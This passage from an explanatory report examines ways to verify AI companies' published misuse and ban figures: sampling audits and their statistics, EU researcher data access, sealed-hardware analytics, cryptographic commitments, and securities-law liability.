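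There seems to be no public example of an auditor recounting chats like this. The closest precedent is in Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits of the largest online services. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes audits of how companies such as Meta and TikTok handle illegal content and protect children. Scott and Jahangir found the documents so long and legalistic that they built an AI tool to search them. The yearly audits in Illinois will check whether AI developers follow their own safety frameworks, which doesn't require recounting chats. Imperial College's test of Anthropic's summaries shows that a company can let outsiders test its data before release, but the researchers tested privacy rather than accuracy.

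### What 5 missed cases in 200 would mean

Suppose a company's software flags 1,100 of its million chats, and its staff confirm that 600 of those are misuse. The company treats the 998,900 unflagged chats as harmless. An auditor draws 200 of the unflagged chats at random and finds that 5 are misuse.

The best estimate of the missed share is 5/200, or 2.5%. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is

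1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share found and *n* the size of the sample. It gives 2.2 percentage points either way. An exact calculation is more reliable when the auditor has found so few cases, and it puts the missed share between 0.8% and 5.7%.

That means the company missed roughly 25,000 cases, though the number could be as low as 8,000 or as high as 57,000. Its recall is 600 out of 25,600, or about 2%, with a range from 1% to 7%. That range is very wide, but the monitoring is poor even if recall is 7%.

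A small sample is much less useful when misuse is rare. Suppose the company missed 1,400 cases, or 0.14% of the supposedly harmless chats. Its recall would be 30%, like Company B's in the earlier comparison of flag counts. A sample of 200 of those chats would contain none of the missed cases about three quarters of the time. When an auditor finds no cases among *n* chats, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). For a sample of 200, that is 1.5%, or 15,000 missed cases. The company could announce that an independent auditor had found no missed misuse, although the result would fit any recall from 4% to 100%.

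An auditor would have to read a sample of about 70,000 chats to find the 100 or so misuse cases needed for an estimate accurate to within a fifth. Reading each chat once, at three minutes per chat, would take 3,500 hours, or about two years of one person's work, and would expose many private conversations. If the auditor wrongly judged one in 1,000 harmless chats to be misuse, the sample would produce about 70 false cases alongside the 98 real ones.

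The auditor can do better by reading more of the chats that the classifier nearly flagged. Suppose 10,000 chats scored just below the threshold for a flag, and 1,200 of the 1,400 missed cases are among them. A typical result would be:

| Group | Chats | Chats read | Misuse found | Chats each case represents | Estimated missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
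| All others | 988,900 | 10,000 | 2 | about 99 | about 200 |

The auditor weights each case by the number of chats it represents, so reading more of the suspicious chats doesn't bias the total. The estimate is 1,400 missed cases, plus or minus about 330, which puts recall between 26% and 36%. A simple random sample would need nearly 50,000 chats to be as precise. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 2 cases in the larger group, because misuse that the classifier rates as entirely harmless is still hard to find.

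Even a large audit has gaps. If the company deleted some chats before it finalized the list, the auditor can't sample them. Some misuse shows only across several conversations, so an auditor who reads them one at a time will miss it. The company also usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

### Access for vetted researchers

Researchers don't depend on the company for their fee, and Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives them a legal route to its data. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two kinds of access. Researchers can ask a very large service directly for public data, such as posts. For data that isn't public, they apply to a national regulator, which sends the company a formal request if they meet the conditions.

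This route now covers one major chatbot, ChatGPT, which the EU added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The law has no category for AI platforms, so ChatGPT counts as a search engine (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). It is unclear whether regulators could use this label to request data about private chats in which ChatGPT didn't search for anything.

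The system is still new, and national regulators were still assessing the 49 applications they had received by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data, though AI features were among the topics. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, written after February 2026, says that the Irish regulator, which covers most of the very large services, had not yet used its power to request data. It also mentions a report that the regulator had rejected one application.

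Researchers may not get the data they need even if a regulator approves their request. Annabell (*Regulating a floating signifier*, 2026) points out that the law never defines "data" and argues that companies interpret it narrowly, as totals and ready-made datasets without names. If OpenAI did this, researchers would receive more totals instead of the data they need to check the existing ones. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, also wants access to respect users' privacy and companies' legitimate interests, so OpenAI could probably object to handing over whole conversations.

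Article 40 is meant for research on systemic risks, such as illegal content or harm to children. A study of how often ChatGPT helps people plan violence might qualify, and it would give an independent estimate to compare with OpenAI's. But the study might cover only European users and a different period, so a different estimate wouldn't prove OpenAI's figure wrong.

### Sealed hardware

Computers can also process chats in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the company running the computer can't look inside. The processor signs a statement identifying the program it is running, and outsiders can check that statement.

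Google uses this for Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that records and transcribes speech. It wants to know, for instance, how many people record meetings and how many record reminders. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain how Google finds out without seeing the transcripts:

1. If the phone's owner has switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone", the phone encrypts some transcripts and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process them.
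2. Before uploading anything, the phone checks that this list appears in a public log. It does the same for the program that holds the decryption keys. Google therefore can't secretly give different phones different rules.
3. The key program runs in sealed hardware too, and gives keys only to programs on the list.
4. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, reads one transcript at a time in sealed hardware and assigns it to a category.
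5. Another sealed program counts the categories, adds noise (with ε = 1 in Google's published example) and releases only the noisy counts.

Outsiders can download the source code, build the programs themselves and check that they match the ones in the log.

This design also prevents a company from redrawing the random noise until it likes the result. According to *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), the key program limits how many results each upload can contribute to. A result stays encrypted until the key program has recorded that use, so the company can't preview many versions and count only the one it prefers against the limit.

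*Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Google's system can handle up to roughly 100,000 inputs in one batch on ordinary processors, without graphics chips. That is less than half the number of conversations in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers. Speed and memory limits make it hard to use models with more than 20 billion parameters, so the system isn't yet suited to classifiers that need a larger model.

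The bigger obstacle is that Google built the system to prove privacy rather than accuracy. The list attached to each upload doesn't specify the question put to the model or the model's weights, because the noise protects users whatever the question is. Cheu and colleagues explain that Google supplies both when the program runs. An AI company using the same design for misuse figures could ask "Does this chat concern a weapon?" in one report and "Does the user describe a definite plan to use a weapon?" in the next. The count would fall, but outsiders would see the same approved program both times.

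The company could prevent this by adding digital fingerprints of the question and the model to the public list. Readers would then know if either had changed. The company could keep the question itself private, since publishing it might help people misuse the model, and let an auditor read it in confidence.

Sealed hardware also can't verify that its inputs are genuine. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could add fake inputs to Google's system, though this wouldn't break its privacy guarantee. But a chatbot company could lower its reported misuse rate by adding a million invented harmless chats. It could also leave out real chats. Google's phones encrypt transcripts before Google receives them, so Google can't read them to pick out the embarrassing ones. A chatbot company normally has readable chats on its own servers and would choose which ones to include.

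The hardware has weaknesses too. Someone who watches the length of encrypted data, the program's timing or its memory use may learn something about the contents. Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers regularly find new leaks of this kind. Outsiders must also trust the chip's maker, which Cheu and colleagues assume doesn't cooperate with the company running the system. Google hopes to use its own chips in future, which would make that assumption harder to accept.

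### Proving a total without opening the records

With a cryptographic proof, readers need not trust a chip. The company first publishes a commitment for each account, which works like a sealed envelope. It hides whether the company banned the account, and the company can't change the contents afterwards. One standard kind of commitment is

*C* = *g*ᵇ × *h*ʳ

where *b* is 1 for a banned account and 0 for any other, *r* is a secret random number, and *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by another public number. If someone multiplies several commitments, the exponents add up, so the product is a commitment to the total number of bans.

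A toy version uses *g* = 2 and *h* = 3, and takes remainders after division by 23. The company banned Ana and Cleo but not Ben, and picked the secret numbers 2 for Ana, 5 for Ben and 3 for Cleo.

| Account | *b* (secret) | *r* (secret) | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 2 × 3² = 18 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 3⁵ = 243, remainder 13 |
| Cleo | 1 | 3 | 2 × 3³ = 54, remainder 8 |

The company then publishes the total number of bans, 2, and the sum of its secret numbers, 10. A reader calculates 18 × 13 × 8 and gets a remainder of 9. Calculating 2² × 3¹⁰ gives the same remainder, so the total is consistent with the commitments.

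With such small numbers the company could still cheat, because a total of 1 and a secret sum of 6 also give 9. Real systems use numbers so large that finding a second pair that gives the same result is believed to be infeasible. They also need a proof that every *b* is 0 or 1, since otherwise the company could reduce the total by entering −1 for a few accounts. If the company publishes a noisy total, it also has to prove that it drew the noise fairly.

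No AI company seems to publish misuse totals with such a proof. The nearest working system may be one that Gascón and Raykova describe, which Google built to measure how well Android's safety software detects unwanted content without the content leaving people's phones. Each phone sends one encrypted message. Google's servers add the messages up while they are still encrypted, and small groups of phones hold the hints needed to unlock only the noisy sum. This keeps individual answers private even if the sealed hardware fails. But hiding the numbers that go into a sum is a different task from proving to the public that a company's total follows from its records.

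A valid proof doesn't show that the records are right. If a classifier misses a chat about explosives, the company commits to a 0 and the proof still works. The company could also leave an account out of the list.

Users could help check the list. Suppose the company gave every banned user a receipt that showed which commitment was theirs and let them confirm that it contained a 1. If the company had left out 5% of its bans at random and 100 banned users checked, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one found a false or missing entry. This wouldn't work for silent flags, because users would learn from the receipt that the company had flagged them. It also wouldn't reveal misuse that the company had missed, because the users responsible would have no reason to complain.

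Commitments could also strengthen an ordinary audit. If the company commits to its chats and their labels before the auditor picks a sample, it can't quietly correct the labels in that sample. This would need much less new technology than a full proof, and OpenAI could do it before publishing its promised Community Safety Report.

### Would legal liability make the figures more honest?

Companies may also be more careful with a number if they can be sued over it. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs to sell shares to the US public. In it, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules had accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

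EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) explains that the estimate covers revenue Anthropic recorded from these customers before it limited or ended their access. Anthropic repeated the 5% to 7% range in an amended filing on 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) puts nine-month revenue at $33.242 billion, so these customers accounted for about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

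The figure covers breaches of the commercial terms as well as the usage policies, and only by customers Anthropic had identified, so it isn't a rate of misuse. It also appears to include what those customers paid for harmless work. If one employee broke the rules, it is unclear whether Anthropic counted everything the employer spent.

Better monitoring could raise or lower the share. Anthropic expanded its detection in August and September and expects the share to shrink, presumably because it will cut customers off sooner. But it also warned that the estimate may change as it discovers violations it had missed, and those would raise the share.

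The US Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't vouch for such figures, and the cover of the filing states that claiming otherwise is a crime. The pressure to be accurate comes mainly from investors, who can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if a registration statement contained an important falsehood when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show that they took reasonable care. But an estimate is harder to challenge than a plain fact, and Anthropic gave a range and warned that it might change.

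A mistake in a voluntary transparency report carries much less risk. Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims, and California's SB 53 covers false statements about catastrophic risk, but a wrong ban count would often fall under neither. Investors could sue over a misleading report, but under the usual fraud rule they would have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

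The incentives differ too. In a transparency report, a company can present a high ban count as a sign of vigilance and a low one as a sign that little misuse occurs. If it understates the revenue at risk in a share filing, investors may sue when that revenue disappears. But investors care about misuse mainly when it affects profits. A person who asks about explosives on a free account brings in almost no revenue and would hardly change the 5% to 7%.

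Holding a company liable for a false number doesn't let anyone check the number on the day it appears. A company's financial auditors don't normally test how it decided which customers had broken its rules. If investors sued and the case went far enough, their lawyers could demand the underlying records, but that could take years and the court might keep them confidential.
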